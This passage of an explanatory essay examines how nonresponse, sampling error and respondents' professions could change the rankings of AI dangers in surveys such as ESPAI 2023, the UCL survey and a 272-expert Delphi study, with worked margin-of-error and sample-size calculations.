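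A lower response rate makes reversal easier, but the effect is small when few people respond. For a lead of 13 points, the total difference needed to reverse it is 14.4 points at a response rate of 10% and 13.5 points at 4%. At the 2020 survey's 56% response rate, it would be about 29 points. The difference between ESPAI's 15% and UCL's 4% is therefore a weak reason to trust one ranking over the other. How respondents came to take part and how large the lead was matter more.

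In the UCL survey, malicious use led "misuse" by only about 26 people. If the 4% response rate is right, roughly 100,000 people didn't respond, and a lead of 27 for "misuse" among them would reverse the order.

The best way to find out what nonrespondents think is to get some of them to answer. Grace suggests in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team could pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. A surveyor could choose 300 nonrespondents at random, offer them $200 each, and ask them only to rate the scenarios. With 150 answers, the lead of false information over dangerous groups would have a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to detect a difference of 15 points but not one of two. A cheaper check would also help. AI Impacts could compare people who responded to the first invitation with those who needed several reminders, since late respondents may be more like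 people who never respond.

### Chance

Chance can also change a ranking, even if respondents are a random sample. For a share p of n people, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For 73% of 1,345 people, that is 2.4 percentage points either way. The ESPAI scenarios at 73%, 73% and 71% are therefore close to a tie, and another random sample from the same group of researchers could well put inequality ahead of authoritarian rulers.

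The same people rated every scenario, so the uncertainty about the gap depends on how much their answers overlap. If fewer than about 14% of respondents were highly concerned about only one of the two dangers, chance would be unlikely to produce even a two-point gap. If concern about one danger were unrelated to concern about the other, about 40% would be highly concerned about only one, and chance could easily explain the gap. The seven-point lead of false information over manipulation of opinion is at least four standard errors, however much the answers overlap.

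A larger sample reduces sampling error but not nonresponse bias. O'Donovan and colleagues describe their survey of more than 4,000 researchers as probably the largest so far. With a sample that size, the figure of 10.6% for malicious use is accurate to about one point for people like those who responded, but they may still differ from the field as a whole.

Tests of wording require especially large samples. By a common rule of thumb, each version in a split-ballot test needs about 16 × p(1 − p) / d² people, where d is the effect the surveyor wants to detect. This gives about a four-in-five chance of finding the effect if it exists. To detect a change of five points in a scenario rated at 73%, each version needs 16 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 0.05² ≈ 1,260 people.

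ESPAI 2023 received 1,345 answers to the concern question. If AI Impacts had split them between two versions, it could have reliably detected only effects of about seven points or more. Two groups of 1,260 would require nearly 17,000 invitations at a 15% response rate, almost as many as AI Impacts successfully sent in 2023. At the 2024 round's 10% rate, they would require about 25,000, more than it sent that year. Showing that a new wording changes the *gap* between two scenarios takes about twice as many people if the two scenarios' ratings are unrelated. A surveyor who wants to study wording should therefore give the test to the whole sample and leave out some other questions.

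### Whether the profession changes the order

The surveys of AI researchers don't show whether another profession would rank the dangers differently. The level of concern can depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two groups' responses to the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The gap of about 30 points is far too large to be due to chance, although the dates and settings also differed. But the statement only concerns extinction, so the responses don't show whether students and voters would rank the sources of risk differently.

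The Delphi study of 272 experts gives some evidence about the order of risks. GlobeNewswire's press release on the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), describes the panel as specialists in AI risk assessment from industry, academia, government and civil society. In the top-three vote that IDM reports, weapons and cyberattacks led disinformation by 26.8% to 22.1%. By contrast, the general AI researchers in ESPAI 2023 put false information well ahead of dangerous groups with powerful tools.

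Specialists in risk may well worry more about weapons than other AI researchers do. But the Delphi panel also used a different list and format, and its members answered two years later and could read one another's reasoning. If all 272 experts voted, weapons and cyberattacks led disinformation by only about 13 people, which would be within the range of chance in a random sample. The panel wasn't a random sample, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

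The 2020 survey is a better comparison in one respect, because people in policy and technical work answered the same questions. Policy specialists leaned towards war and misuse, and technical specialists towards misalignment, by about five points. This is weak evidence, because there were only 75 respondents, but a difference of that size could decide a close ranking. Suppose that 55% of technical experts and 40% of policy experts consider misalignment a greater danger than misuse. Misalignment then ranks first only if more than two thirds of the panel are technical experts, so inviting ten more people from ministries could put misuse first.

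In a more recent survey, from early October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Most still saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With 103 people, the margin of error is nine or ten points even if the sample is random, so the survey can support a broad preference but not a detailed ranking.

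To distinguish the effect of profession from that of the question, a surveyor would have to give several professions the same list during the same weeks and publish each group's ranking separately. To combine the rankings, the surveyor would also have to weight each profession by the number of people who work in it, or give a reason for weighting them equally.
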